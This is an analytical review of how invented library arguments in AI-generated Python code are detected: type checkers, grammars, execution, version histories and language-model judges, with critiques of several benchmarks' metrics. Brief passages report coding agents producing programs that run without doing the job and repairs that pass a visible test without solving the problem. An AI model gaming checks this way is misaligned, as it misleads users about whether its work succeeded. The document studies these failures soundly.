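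A type checker can raise false alarms when its record of a signature is wrong. In a bug report on GitHub, mypy rejected the argument `reject_bytes` in a call to `dumps`. The argument was real, but the library had added it recently and the stubs in typeshed did not yet include it. Outdated stubs can also hide errors if they list a parameter that the library has since removed. Decorators can cause false alarms too. Users of Flyte, a system for running data-processing jobs, found that Pyright rejected a valid call to a decorated function. It reported that the function had no parameter named `src_dir`, which it does have, and that the call was missing an argument for `fn`, which is not one of the function's parameters. Pyright had matched the arguments correctly, but to the wrong signature.

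### Three tools on three benchmarks

Miranda-Pena and colleagues measured how much static tools catch in practice. They collected Python code from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and three small open models (Gemma 2 2B, Granite 3B and Qwen3 8B), all well behind today's best models. The tasks came from three benchmarks that require libraries and include tests. DS-1000 has 1,000 data-science problems covering 7 libraries, Odex has 945 problems covering 79 libraries, and BigCodeBench has 1,140 problems covering 139 libraries. The researchers skipped Odex problems that need no library.

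They ran mypy and Pyright with automatically generated stubs. Their third tool was a grammar, a set of rules for what text is allowed, which they also used to restrict what a model can write. They built it from the documentation that Python's `inspect` module extracts from each library, with a rule for each function and variants for optional and repeated arguments. The rules apply only where the code contains a library's name or usual alias, such as `np.` for NumPy, and all other text is allowed.

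The table gives the lowest and highest results across the six models. "Imaginary features" are programs that stop with one of the four Python errors described earlier.

| Benchmark | Tool | Precision, all errors | Recall, all errors | Recall, imaginary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Pyright | 50–95% | 55–70% | 39–85% |
| | mypy | 16–65% | 23–46% | 26–53% |
| | Grammar | 34–57% | 10–15% | 13–20% |
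| Odex | Pyright | 39–76% | 22–82% | 26–71% |
| | mypy | 39–85% | 4–81% | 12–70% |
| | Grammar | 35–61% | 8–15% | 8–18% |
| BigCodeBench | Pyright | 28–70% | 16–41% | 14–44% |
| | mypy | 16–55% | 5–10% | 3–10% |
| | Grammar | 19–45% | 4–22% | 6–19% |

Pyright did best overall, but its results depended heavily on the benchmark. It flagged 75% to 85% of the imaginary features that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 produced on DS-1000, but only 14% to 24% of those they produced on BigCodeBench. The paper's headline range for all errors, 16% to 70%, leaves out the 82% detected on Odex.

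The precision figures mean little until one compares them with chance. A tool that flagged programs at random would have a precision equal to the share of programs that contain an error. The paper's totals suggest that "error" here means that the program stopped with an exception. On BigCodeBench that happened to 20% to 22% of the programs from the three larger models, and mypy's precision for those models was 16% to 24%. On DS-1000 the error rate was 23% to 27% and mypy's precision was 16% to 26%. For these models, then, a warning from mypy said almost nothing about whether the program would crash. Pyright's warnings were more informative, with a precision of 50% to 61% on DS-1000 and 28% to 34% on BigCodeBench. (Some of the flagged programs that ran to the end may still have given wrong answers.)

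The same comparison undercuts the best result on Odex. About 43% of GPT-4's Odex programs crashed. Pyright's precision there was also 43%, and its recall was 82%. These figures imply that Pyright flagged roughly four-fifths of all the programs, whether they worked or not. A likely reason, according to Miranda-Pena and colleagues, is that many Odex answers are functions that return nothing, which the type checkers flag.

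Mypy skips unannotated functions by default, which may partly explain its very low recall on BigCodeBench, where the answer is normally a complete function. Speed was not much of an obstacle for any tool. Mypy averaged about one second per program, and Pyright and the grammar each averaged about two and a half.

### A precision that could only be 1

For imaginary features, the paper reports a precision of 1 for every static tool, model and benchmark. That would mean no false alarms, which seems inconsistent with the table above.

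The explanation seems to be which programs the researchers scored. Precision is *TP* / (*TP* + *FP*), where *TP* is the number of flagged programs that have the fault and *FP* is the number of flagged programs that don't. The paper defines its measure of recall over programs that contain an imaginary feature. If precision uses the same set, *FP* must be zero because every program has the fault, so any tool that flags at least one of them scores 1, even if it flags every program it checks.

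The paper's other figures support this reading. Every program with an imaginary feature also counts as having an error. So if a tool's warnings are scored over the whole benchmark, its precision on imaginary features cannot be higher than its precision on all errors. For mypy on GPT-4's DS-1000 answers, that limit is 16%. The only imperfect score is 0.98, for the language-model judge that the study used as a baseline, and the paper does not explain it.

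### Caught for the right reason

Recall has a similar weakness, because a faulty program counts as caught even if the tool's warning is about something else. Miranda-Pena and colleagues therefore examined 600 failures by hand, 200 from each benchmark, split equally among GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Granite. For each failure, they recorded whether a tool had flagged it, whether the tool had identified the real fault, and whether a tool of that kind could plausibly have done so. Two people labelled part of the sample and agreed fairly well, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

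| Benchmark | Tool | Flagged | Flagged for the right reason | Catchable in principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | mypy or Pyright | 56.7% | 37.6% | 77.0% |
| | Grammar | 11.2% | 7.9% | 18.0% |
| Odex | mypy or Pyright | 19.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
| | Grammar | 6.5% | 2.5% | 10.5% |
| BigCodeBench | mypy or Pyright | 23.0% | 10.0% | 48.5% |
| | Grammar | 8.5% | 5.0% | 7.0% |

On Odex, only about one warning in five pointed to the real fault. The Odex row is also hard to reconcile with the automatic results. Pyright's recall on imaginary features averages 49% for these four models, yet the annotators recorded only 19% as flagged by either type checker. They may have ignored warnings about functions that return nothing, but the paper does not say so.

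The paper's claim that static methods have an upper bound of 77% comes from the last column. That figure is for DS-1000, the most favourable benchmark, and the bound on BigCodeBench is 48.5%. Many of the remaining failures come from vague tasks or faulty tests, which can't be detected by examining the code. The column also depends on the annotators' judgement of what a better tool could do. Such a tool would have to track how types change as data moves through a program, including inside the unnamed functions that pandas programs often apply to each row.

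These figures are limited evidence about invented arguments. Problems with the flow of data or control caused 34% to 57% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, while failures that a tool could settle by consulting the library's definitions made up only 6% to 15%. Most invented arguments would presumably fall in the second group, but the study does not report recall for it separately. A checker that has found the right function and has an accurate signature without `**kwargs` will catch any invented argument, so recall on invented arguments could be much higher than recall on all failures. Someone who cares only about library calls could also avoid the warnings about return values by ignoring everything except warnings about calls and missing names.

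One of the grammar's misses shows how an invented argument escapes:

```python
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\\W')
```

`CountVectorizer`, which counts the words in a collection of texts, is part of the machine-learning library scikit-learn and has no parameter called `punctuation_pattern`. The grammar contained the information needed to reject that name but didn't apply it, because it only checks calls that include the library's name or alias, and the program had imported `CountVectorizer` directly. Miranda-Pena and colleagues considered removing that condition, but the grammar would then raise false alarms elsewhere. Making it follow import statements would require features that llama.cpp, the software they used, does not have. A type checker does follow imports, so it should catch this call if it has scikit-learn's signatures.

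The grammar also rejected `tf.int32`, a valid TensorFlow data type, because the documentation it was based on did not list the name. Both type checkers missed the faulty `random.choice` call described in the first section because the stub did not specify how many dimensions the array must have.

### Following a chain of methods

The Hallucination Inspector, which Tileria and colleagues built for rewritten Android code, works on code fragments and resolves types in a more limited way. A Java compiler would catch most of the errors the Inspector looks for, but it needs a complete project.

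Its knowledge comes from the machine-readable API description that Google distributes with Android's development tools. The researchers turned this into a table that lists the constants and methods of every class, including those a class inherits from others. To check a constant, the Inspector just looks it up. Methods often come in chains, in which each call acts on the result of the previous one, and for these it goes from left to right:

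1. It finds the type of the first object. If the chain starts with a class name or creates a new object, the code states the type. If it starts with a variable, the Inspector looks for the variable's type in the surrounding code.
2. It checks whether the table lists the next method under that type. If not, it reports a "phantom member".
3. If the method exists but returns nothing and another call follows, it reports a "broken chain".
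4. Otherwise it takes the method's return type as the new current type and goes back to step 2.

In one of the paper's examples, a model has to describe a sound to Android with an `AudioAttributes.Builder` object. A correct chain might begin `new AudioAttributes.Builder().setUsage(...)`. The table lists `setUsage` under `Builder` with return type `Builder`, so the Inspector can go on to check the next call. The model instead called `setStreamType`, which `Builder` does not have, an error the Inspector can report at step 2. The model also used a nonexistent constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which a simple lookup can detect.

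Tileria and colleagues tested the Inspector on answers from Codestral and Qwen2.5 to 51 rewriting tasks. It raised no false alarms (precision 1.00), and it caught 19 of the 21 Codestral answers with a hallucination (recall 0.90) and 19 of the 26 from Qwen2.5 (recall 0.73). Unlike the perfect score in the study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues, the precision here could have been lower, because the test included 55 answers without a hallucination.

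The table stores signatures such as `setUsage(int)`, but the Inspector compares only method names and return types. It doesn't check whether the arguments fit the method, so it missed wrong argument types and real method names used with the wrong parameters, as mentioned in the first section. Such calls are Java's nearest equivalent of an invented argument. The Inspector also missed errors in callbacks, which are functions that a program gives Android to call later. It can check a method only if the code fragment shows where the object came from.

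The paper's suggested repair for the audio example passes `CONTENT_TYPE_MUSIC` to `setUsage`, but in Android that constant belongs with `setContentType`. The Inspector would still accept the call because both names exist.

### Checking names without parameters

Khati, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Deterministic AST Analysis*, report a similar result for Python, with no false alarms and a recall of 87.6% on 200 snippets. The paper opens with invented parameters as its main example of the problem, but its experiment does not test them.

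The tool reads the import statements in a snippet, loads each library and lists its functions. For pandas, it adds common methods of tables and columns. It then looks up every function name in the snippet. The paper describes a knowledge base of function names, common aliases such as `np`, and a few hints about which function suits which purpose. It does not include parameters, so the tool could not recognise an invented one.

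The test set has none to recognise either. Khati and colleagues had GPT-5 produce snippets for five common libraries and selected 161 faulty ones and 39 clean ones. The faults fall into three groups:

| Fault | Example | Snippets | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled function | `pd.read_exel` | 110 | 84.5% |
| Missing import | `read_csv` with no mention of pandas | 48 | 97.9% |
| Function unsuited to the file | `pd.read_excel` on a `.csv` file | 3 | 33.3% |

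Khati and colleagues argue that type checkers such as mypy often miss nonexistent functions like `pd.read_exel`. But by default, mypy checks for names that a module does not define and for names that nothing in the file defines. With stubs for the five libraries, those two checks should cover the first two groups, or 158 of the 161 faults. The paper does not report how mypy does on the same snippets, so it gives no evidence that the new tool finds more faults than mypy. The tool also has some surprising misses, such as `plt.plotx`, a misspelling of `plt.plot` that a complete list of the plotting library's functions would have exposed.

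Extending the tool to parameters should not be difficult. It already loads each library, and from there `inspect` can supply most of the signatures.

The absence of false alarms is weak evidence because the test included only 39 clean snippets. A tool that wrongly flagged 7% of clean code would still have about a 6% chance of flagging none of them, so the result doesn't rule out a rate that high. Precision also depends on the mix of snippets. Four-fifths of the test set is faulty, whereas most of the code a tool checks in ordinary use is probably fine. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 snippets contain a fault. With a recall of 87.6%, the tool would find about 88 of them. If it also flagged 7% of the 900 clean snippets, it would raise 63 false alarms, and its precision would be about 58% instead of 100%.

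## What does running the code prove, and for which version of the library?

Static tools often fail because they cannot identify which function a call refers to. Running the program avoids this problem because Python has to find the real function before calling it. Python then checks the arguments against the function's signature, and an invented argument usually stops the program with a `TypeError` that names it. AWS's Python library checks arguments itself and raises a different type of error, so a count of `TypeError`s would miss an invented argument like `LifecycleHookToken`.

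### What a run can miss

Python tests a call's arguments only when the program reaches that call. This invented function uses the earlier `resize`, which has no `compression` parameter:

```python
def save_preview(photo, small=True):
    if small:
        return resize(photo, 200)
    return resize(photo, 800, compression=75)
```

`save_preview(photo)` runs without trouble, and so does every test that leaves `small` at its default. The error appears only when somebody passes `small=False`. Pyright would report it before the code runs because it checks both branches.

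A program can also hide the error, because programmers often wrap a risky step in a `try` block that catches any exception and carries on. This includes a `TypeError`, so the program may skip the picture and finish normally. If nothing catches the error, the run ends there, and any faulty calls further down stay hidden until someone fixes the first one. Counting errors from single runs therefore gives only a minimum number of faulty calls.

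Some code cannot run where it is checked. The library may be missing, or the code may be a fragment of a larger project, like the Android answers that Tileria and colleagues studied. A call to a cloud service may need an account, and it may do damage. For example, testing the arguments of Azure's `delete_blobs` on real files could delete them. Testing the corrected call in the AWS example would require an account with a server in the waiting state. And if a function silently ignores unknown arguments, as `draw_line` did earlier, running the code produces no error.

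### Willison's argument

In *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison argues that developers worry too much about invented methods and libraries. Running the code immediately produces an error, which the developer can fix or paste back into the model. Coding agents often run the code and fix the error themselves. Prose has no such test, so readers have to know enough to doubt a false statement. Willison thinks the real danger in generated code is mistakes that don't produce an error when the code runs.

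The argument holds only if somebody runs the faulty line. Willison partly concedes this when he says he regretted nearly every time he assumed that untested code worked, including code in branches that rarely run. He recommends testing by hand, which is sound advice but hard to follow when the code needs a cloud account or runs only after a rare failure.

Even so, unexecuted branches barely weaken his comparison. A logical mistake in the same branch would be just as hidden, and the invented argument at least causes a visible error once the branch runs. That error can come at a bad time, though, since code for restoring a backup may run for the first time on the day someone needs it.

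Running generated code is an unsafe way to check whether its libraries are real. Miranda-Pena and colleagues point out that an attacker who notices a library name that models often invent can publish a malicious package under that name. A developer who installs the package and runs the code to test it has then run the attacker's program, possibly without any error, so the library has to be checked before the code is run.

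### Programs that run without doing the job

A project on machine-learning models supports Willison's larger claim that the worst mistakes are the ones that run. The website Hugging Face hosts millions of models, many without working code to run them. In *Bolo*, Li, Petrovic and Park (2026) had an AI agent write or repair this code. The agent could run each program to test it, and kept trying until one ran without error or it reached a limit of 50 actions.

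Some of the programs that ran never used the model. One example in the paper bypasses the input and contains only a few print statements. An invented program of the same kind might be:

```python
model = load_model("cat-detector")
print("Inference complete")
```

Li and colleagues call this "code hallucination". It is a different fault from an invented argument, since every program in question has already run without error. To find it they built HalluVer, which examines a program without running it. HalluVer parses the code into a syntax tree and builds a data-flow graph, a map of which values feed into which others. It then looks for three things:

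1. A library call loads the right model.
2. A library call applies the model to the input.
3. The result of that call reaches the program's output.

HalluVer recognises the calls in the first two steps using a list of functions that the researchers compiled for Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library. It flags any program that is missing a step. The program above passes the first step and fails the second.

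The researchers tested HalluVer on programs for models that Transformers' standard interface is meant to run, and on programs for models that are labelled as Transformers models but that the interface does not cover. A human expert checked every flagged program and an equal number of unflagged ones.

| | Standard interface | Outside the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that ran without error | 481 | 1,316 |
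| Flagged by HalluVer | 91 | 119 |
| Flagged correctly | 67 | 71 |
| Flagged wrongly | 24 | 48 |
| Unflagged programs checked | 91 | 119 |
| Faulty programs among those | 1 | 0 |

At least 14% of the programs in the first group and 5% in the second ran without error but did not do what they were meant to do. A clean run is evidently weak evidence that a program works when the agent's own test is whether the program runs.

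The paper reports a precision of about 79% to 80% for HalluVer, but this excludes 36 false alarms on programs that its list of functions was not designed to cover. Including them lowers precision to 74% in the first group and 60% in the second. The reported recall of 98.5% and 100% is also probably too high, because it counts only the misses the expert found in a sample of the unflagged programs. In the first group, the expert found one miss among 91 programs, which suggests about four among all 390 and a recall of roughly 94%. Recall in the second group is less certain. If 30 of its 1,197 unflagged programs were faulty, recall would be only 70%, but a sample of 119 would still have about a 5% chance of containing none of them.

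### Crashes that begin with the benchmark

A crash does not prove that the model invented something, either. When Miranda-Pena and colleagues traced the 600 failures they had examined by hand to their causes, many led back to the task or its tests:

| Cause | DS-1000 | Odex | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions unclear about the input | 0.0% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Instructions unclear about the output | 1.1% | 30.3% | 26.6% |
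| Mistake in the test | 2.8% | 4.0% | 6.5% |
| Test allows only one of several valid solutions | 15.8% | 4.0% | 11.6% |
| Total | 19.7% | 44.9% | 52.2% |

On BigCodeBench, more than half of the sampled "imaginary features" were not clearly the model's fault. In a common case, the task mentions a "dataset", the model writes code for a pandas table, and the test supplies a NumPy array. The program crashes when it calls a table method on the array, although the method is real and the model's guess about the input was reasonable. Other tests crash while setting up their own data. Tests can also be too narrow. A program can set a chart's title in several ways, so a test that checks only one place fails some correct programs.

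Instruction length explains little about why tasks are unclear. The researchers connect unclear tasks with short instructions, and instructions average 88 characters on Odex and 872 on DS-1000. But BigCodeBench's instructions average 663 characters and are to blame nearly as often as Odex's.

They also repeated their analysis without the questions they had found unclear or faulty, and the models' ranking barely changed. However, they removed only 3% to 8% of the questions, apparently just the ones found in the sample. Similar problems probably remain in the questions nobody inspected.

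A checker needs more than the type of error to establish that an argument is invented. It should confirm that the error message is about an unexpected keyword, that the function that rejected the keyword belongs to the library, and that the keyword is absent from that function's signature. The last check can give different results for different versions of the library.

### Invented or out of date?

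In one example from Miranda-Pena and colleagues, a model has to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart in which a line joins each point to a baseline. It uses the plotting library Matplotlib:

```python
plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)
```

`use_line_collection`, which the paper labels an imaginary parameter, was once a real parameter of Matplotlib's `stem` function. According to Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.3.0*, `stem` began to use `use_line_collection=True` by default in that version. *API Changes for 3.8.0* lists `use_line_collection=False` among the features removed. The model passed `True`, so the paper's label suggests that the version the researchers installed no longer accepted the parameter at all. Human programmers used it too. The developer Rohlfing deleted `use_line_collection=True` from a project's plotting code because Matplotlib had deprecated it, meaning that the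 library still accepted the argument but discouraged its use, usually before removing it.

The newer version of Matplotlib rejects the model's program because of a harmless leftover argument. The program's real mistake is that it draws a vertical plot, which is not what the task asked for, and an older version that still accepted the argument would have run it without an error.

The paper illustrates its four error types with one example each, and three of these also involve things that exist or once did:

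| Labelled imaginary | What it is |
|---|---|
| `suffixes` in `pd.DataFrame` | Invented for this function, though pandas' `merge` has a parameter of that name |
| `tf.Session` | Part of TensorFlow 1. TensorFlow 2 keeps it under the longer name `tf.compat.v1.Session` |
| `sklearn.externals.joblib` | A copy of the joblib library inside scikit-learn, deprecated in version 0.21 and removed in 0.23 |
| `numpy_indexed` | A real package, evidently missing from the test environment |

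An argument is "invented" only relative to one version of the library, so the term covers two different faults. The name may never have existed, or it may belong to an older or newer version. The call fails either way, but the repairs differ. Rohlfing found that release notes often give a replacement for an outdated name or show that the argument is no longer necessary. If the name never existed, someone has to work out what the call was meant to do.

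A checker can tell an invented name from one that belongs to a different version of the library by testing it against several versions. If the target version accepts the name, it is valid. If only another version accepts it, the name is out of date or too new, and if no version does, the model made it up.

The library version can also determine whether a run reveals a fault. According to Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.0.0*, `stem` began to raise `TypeError` for unknown keywords in that release. Previously it issued only a deprecation warning, so an invented keyword would not have stopped the program. Version 3.8.0 made a similar change to `tripcolor`, which had been ignoring extra positional arguments.

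A valid call can also change its effect between versions. The `markerfmt` argument of `stem` controls how the points look. Passing only a colour used to produce a solid line with no markers, but now produces round markers, according to Matplotlib's *API Changes for 3.6.0*. Binding the arguments to the signature gives the same result in both versions, even though the plots differ.

A verdict on a call should therefore name the library version it applies to. That should be the version the program will use, which is often not the latest. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) examined about 70,000 files in which public Python projects list the libraries they need, and found many projects tied to versions well behind the newest release. In Python, `importlib.metadata.version("matplotlib")` returns the installed version, so a checker can easily record it. A new program may not have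 a fixed version yet. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) notes that most tests give the model a version and ask for matching code, whereas in practice the model may have to choose the version first.

### How well models keep versions apart

Cipollone and colleagues distinguish invented parameters from outdated ones most clearly. They installed 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy separately, extracted each version's signatures and compared them with the official documentation. A program can use this history to classify any parameter a model writes as "anachronistic" if the function had it only in another version, or "unknown" if the function had it in none of the versions covered.

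The study tested 13 models on two tasks that involve parameters. In one, the model completes a call in real code, given the function's name and the library version. In the other, it writes the function's full signature from memory. These are the results for GPT-5.5, one of the two strongest models in the study, on functions whose signatures had changed. Each figure is a share of the parameters the model wrote.

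| Library | Completing a call: other version | Completing a call: unknown | Recalling a signature: other version | Recalling a signature: unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 1.5% | 2.5% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| NumPy | 2.2% | 5.0% | 4.0% | 6.1% |
| SciPy | 1.9% | 2.4% | 4.5% | 16.2% |

Unknown names outnumber outdated ones in every row, and for most of the other models too. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that confusion between versions, rather than fabrication, drives the errors. Some of the unknown names may be legitimate, because a function can accept them through `**kwargs`, and others may come from versions older than the ones covered. Even so, the figures don't support the idea that most wrong parameters are merely out of date.

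Telling the models which version to use made no measurable difference to whether they chose the right function. The models were tested without tools or extended reasoning. When three of them were allowed to reason at length about PyTorch, scores rose, but the gap between scores on changed and unchanged functions still widened in newer releases.

The same study also found that models rarely chose a function missing from the target version. A model that does not know about a change tends to use a familiar function that works in most versions. Such code can pass static checks and run without error, so neither check reveals that the model's knowledge is out of date.

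*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can write code that works with a specific library version. It contains 328 handwritten problems, each based on a change between versions of one of 26 Python libraries. The most common kind of change involved an argument or attribute. Each prompt names a version, and hidden tests run the answer with that version installed. The strongest models tested, including OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48% to 51% of the problems, but those models are now well behind the best. The benchmark has no matching set of problems without a version change, so it cannot show how many failures came from confusing versions rather than from ordinary mistakes.

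In one of the problems, the model has to draw a violin plot with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library seaborn. GPT-4o mini passed the deprecated argument `bw` instead of its replacements, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The reported failure is an assertion that `bw` should not be used, with no `TypeError`. It seems that seaborn still accepted the old name and the program failed only because the test checked for it.

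The same study offers some support for Willison's claim that models can repair errors once they see them. When Misra and colleagues showed the models the error from a visible test and let them try again, GPT-4.1 mini's score on the hidden tests rose from 44% to 68%, and the number of `TypeError`s across models fell by 60% to 70%. But scores on the visible tests rose even more, so some repairs passed the test the model had seen without solving the problem.

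In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models, all small or old by current standards, on 270 updates to Python libraries released after the models' training data ended. The updates covered 45 deprecated or removed functions, 128 modified ones and 97 new ones. The models wrote an example of each updated function, and the researchers ran it in the library version that introduced the change.

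With only a short description of the update, 75% of the programs made some attempt to use it, and 43% of those ran. With the full documentation, 93% made some attempt, and 66% of those ran. As a share of all programs, roughly a third used the update and ran when the models had only the description, compared with three-fifths when they had the full documentation. Modified functions were the hardest, perhaps because the models had learned the old versions. Wrong parameters, including wrong names, types and order, accounted for 27% of the execution failures that remained under the best prompts.

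Ashik and colleagues treat a successful run as a sign that the model used the update fully and correctly. The Bolo programs show that this is too generous. The model also wrote the example itself, and no separate test checked its output, so the true success rates are probably lower.

Deprecated calls also inflate execution results, because they run until the library removes them. Ashik and colleagues cite a study by Wang and colleagues, who found that models used deprecated functions at rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) scores each answer twice, with a lenient score that accepts deprecated calls that still work and a strict score that accepts only current ones. Among the specially adapted models, the best strict score was 27%. That model's lenient score was about 5 percentage points higher, so nearly one in six of its answers that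 passed the lenient test relied on a deprecated call.

### When the documentation and the code disagree

Fixing the library version does not always settle whether a call is valid, because the documentation can differ from the code within the same release. PyTorch's `torch.Size`, which describes the dimensions of an array, has been available since the earliest releases, but Cipollone and colleagues found that the official documentation did not list it until version 2.4, in July 2024. Until then, a checker that relied on the documentation would have rejected valid code that used it.

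They counted a function as present in a version only if the documentation and the installed library agreed. They left the function's status undecided in the 3.4% of cases where the two conflicted too badly to settle it. That share ranged from under 1% for SciPy to about 5% for PyTorch. If a function disappeared from the documentation but stayed in the code, they treated it as deprecated, so their benchmark can mark a call as wrong even though it runs.

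That rule makes sense for judging whether code is good practice, since a library's documentation tells users what its developers intend to support. To predict whether a call will bind, a checker should use the installed code. The two can differ, as they did for Matplotlib's `SymLogNorm`, which sets up a logarithmic scale. Before version 3.3.0, its documentation gave the base of the logarithm as 10, while the code used *e*, about 2.718. It had no `base` parameter, so a model that followed the documentation and passed `base=10` would have written an invalid call. Without that argument, the call would have run but produced the wrong scale.

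## How does a language-model judge check a call against documentation?

To use a language model as a judge, an evaluator gives it some code and asks whether the library calls are correct, usually after supplying documentation or letting the model search for it. The judge can work without the record of signatures that static tools need or the library itself, which execution needs.

### Why evaluators use a model

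The main attraction of a language-model judge is that it needs no setup. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies of such judges in software engineering, 27 of which judged generated code. It notes that testing code by running it takes a lot of human work, because people have to write the tests and configure the environments.

Testing code by running it takes much more work when the questions are open-ended. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) asks models for five Scala libraries that implement a gossip protocol, a way for servers to pass information to one another. The answer could name almost any package. Running the code would require installing whatever the model named, which is risky if an attacker has registered an invented name. A language-model judge can look up the names instead.

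A judge can also read prose, so it could reject a call to `complete_lifecycle_action` that has neither a token nor an instance ID, even though AWS's parameter list does not show that one of them is required.

Language-model judges and the Hallucination Inspector described earlier can both check code fragments. The Inspector uses a fixed table of Android's functions partly because Tileria and colleagues consider language-model judges prone to sycophancy (agreeing with what they are shown) and to optimism about the code. A table lookup also gives the same result every time, but a model may not.

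### From code to verdict

He and colleagues define a judge as a function with four inputs and three outputs. In symbols:

*J*(*T*, *C*, *X*, *R*) → (*Y*, *E*, *F*)

*T* is the type of evaluation, such as scoring one item or ranking several. *C* is the set of criteria, *X* the item to judge and *R* an optional reference. The judge returns a result *Y* and, optionally, an explanation *E* and suggestions for improvement *F*. For a library call, *X* is the code, *C* is whether the library accepts the call, and *R* is the documentation. A complete check has six steps:

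1. Extract the library calls from the code.
2. Identify the library, the function and the version for each call.
3. Obtain the documentation for that function in that version.
4. Compare each keyword with the listed parameters, and check that the call supplies every required argument.
5. Give a verdict and a reason for it.
6. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Some of these steps don't need a model. An ordinary parser can list the calls in a complete program, and binding does the comparison in step 4 once it has a signature. The model is most useful in steps 2 and 3. If a fragment calls `df.merge(...)` and never defines `df`, a type checker can't determine what `df` is, but a model will guess that it is a pandas table, because programmers usually give pandas tables that name. The guess will often be right, but people reading the verdict can't tell that it depends on a guess unless the judge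 has to write the guess down.

### What the judge can see

Judges differ most in the evidence they have for step 3. The "blind judge" in *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), which is not specific to code, is at one extreme because it receives a question and an answer but no reference material. It returns a probability of hallucination, a confidence score and its reasoning. Its instructions list signs to look for, such as suspiciously specific details, false confidence and contradictions of widely known facts.

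Those signs are more useful for detecting invented biographies than invented arguments. The invented name `LifecycleHookToken` contradicts no widely known fact and is no more specific than the real one, `LifecycleActionToken`. Without the documentation, a judge has to recall the real parameter list, and it may have learned the library from much the same text as the model that made the mistake.

If the prompt includes the function's signature, the judge can compare the call against it instead of relying on recall. The evaluator must then identify the function and supply the right signature. A judge with web search finds the documentation itself, so it can check calls to libraries for which nobody prepared documentation. However, it may find a page for another version, a blog post, or nothing at all.

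A judge could also have tools that inspect an installed library, for example by running `inspect.signature` or `bind`. Python then compares the call with the signature, and the model only has to choose the function and interpret whatever the signature leaves out. This gives the most direct evidence, but someone has to install the right version of the library, which takes away the convenience of using a judge.

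| Evidence | Can it show that an argument does not exist? | Likely wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Memory alone | Only if the judge remembers the full parameter list | Accepts a plausible invented name |
| Signature in the prompt | Yes, unless the function takes `**kwargs` | Rejects a real name that the signature does not list |
| Pages from web search | Only if the page has a complete list for the right version | Treats a failed search as proof that the name is invented |
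| Inspection of the installed library | Yes, unless the function takes `**kwargs` | Applies the rules of the wrong version |

### HalluHard's coding judge

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues, relies on web search. Its 950 opening questions are about law, research, medicine and coding, and the 200 coding questions cover Python, R, Scala and Elixir. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, so each tested model gives 600 coding responses.

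For law, research and medicine, the benchmark uses a judge that extracts each claim that cites a source, searches up to five times for evidence on it, and reads the full text of the pages it selects. Fan and colleagues decided against this method for code because programs often define their own functions. If a program defines a helper called `clean_rows`, a web search for that name would probably find nothing, and the judge could wrongly report the function as invented.

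They therefore give the whole response to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, which can search the web. C4DT's *HalluHard* (2026), a catalogue page for the benchmark's software, lists this as a separate mode called `coding_direct`. The judge looks for three kinds of hallucination, but its instructions do not quite match the paper's definitions:

| Kind | Definition in the paper | Instruction to the judge |
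|---|---|---|
| Installation | Installing a package or version that does not exist | Incorrect installation instructions |
| Import | Importing a package that does not exist, or a function that the package lacks | Packages or modules that do not exist |
| Function call | Calling a function that does not exist, or inventing arguments for a real one | Functions or parameters that do not exist, and incorrect claims about behaviour |

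One of the paper's examples of an import hallucination is `from numpy import dataframe`. NumPy exists but has no `dataframe`, so a judge that followed its instructions literally might classify this as a function hallucination or miss it. A correct call with an inaccurate comment also counts as a function hallucination under the instructions, but not under the definition.

Both versions clearly include invented arguments. The paper's example is `json.loads(s, ignore_comments=True)`, which calls Python's standard function for reading JSON, a common text format for data. Neither version mentions missing required arguments, wrong positions or wrong types. A judge might report a missing required argument as an incorrect claim about how the function behaves, or ignore it because nothing in the call is made up. Neither version has a rule about omitted optional arguments either. The judge should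 accept a call that omits one, since everything in the call exists, whereas the Berkeley checker rejects the call if the answer key requires that argument.

The judge's instructions do not mention library versions. This conflicts with Fan and colleagues' general definition of hallucination, which is meant to exclude errors caused by stale training data. By that definition, using Matplotlib's old `use_line_collection` argument would not be a hallucination. But the coding judge only has to decide whether a parameter exists, and its web search may well find current documentation, where the parameter is missing.

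The coding judge has no extraction step. It decides for itself which calls deserve a search and does not have to list the ones it checked, so a clean verdict could mean that it verified every call or only a few. Once it finds one hallucination of a given kind, its instructions tell it to stop looking for others of that kind. It returns a short reason, with evidence or links, and a true-or-false answer for each kind. If any answer is true, the whole response counts as hallucinated:

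*H* = (hallucinated responses ÷ all responses) × 100%

A response with one invented argument therefore scores the same as one with ten. The judge's answer for function calls also combines invented arguments with nonexistent functions and false claims about behaviour, so HalluHard's published rates do not measure how often models invent arguments, however accurate the judge is.

The coding judge also has to answer true or false even when its search finds nothing, because it has no option to report that it could not check a call. The instructions for legal claims do include such an option. If the judge of legal claims cannot open a source for technical reasons, it answers "N/A" and does not count a hallucination, and the hallucination rate for claims includes only those the judge could verify. The coding instructions end by referring to further rules in a system prompt, which the paper does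 not print. Those rules may fill some of these gaps.

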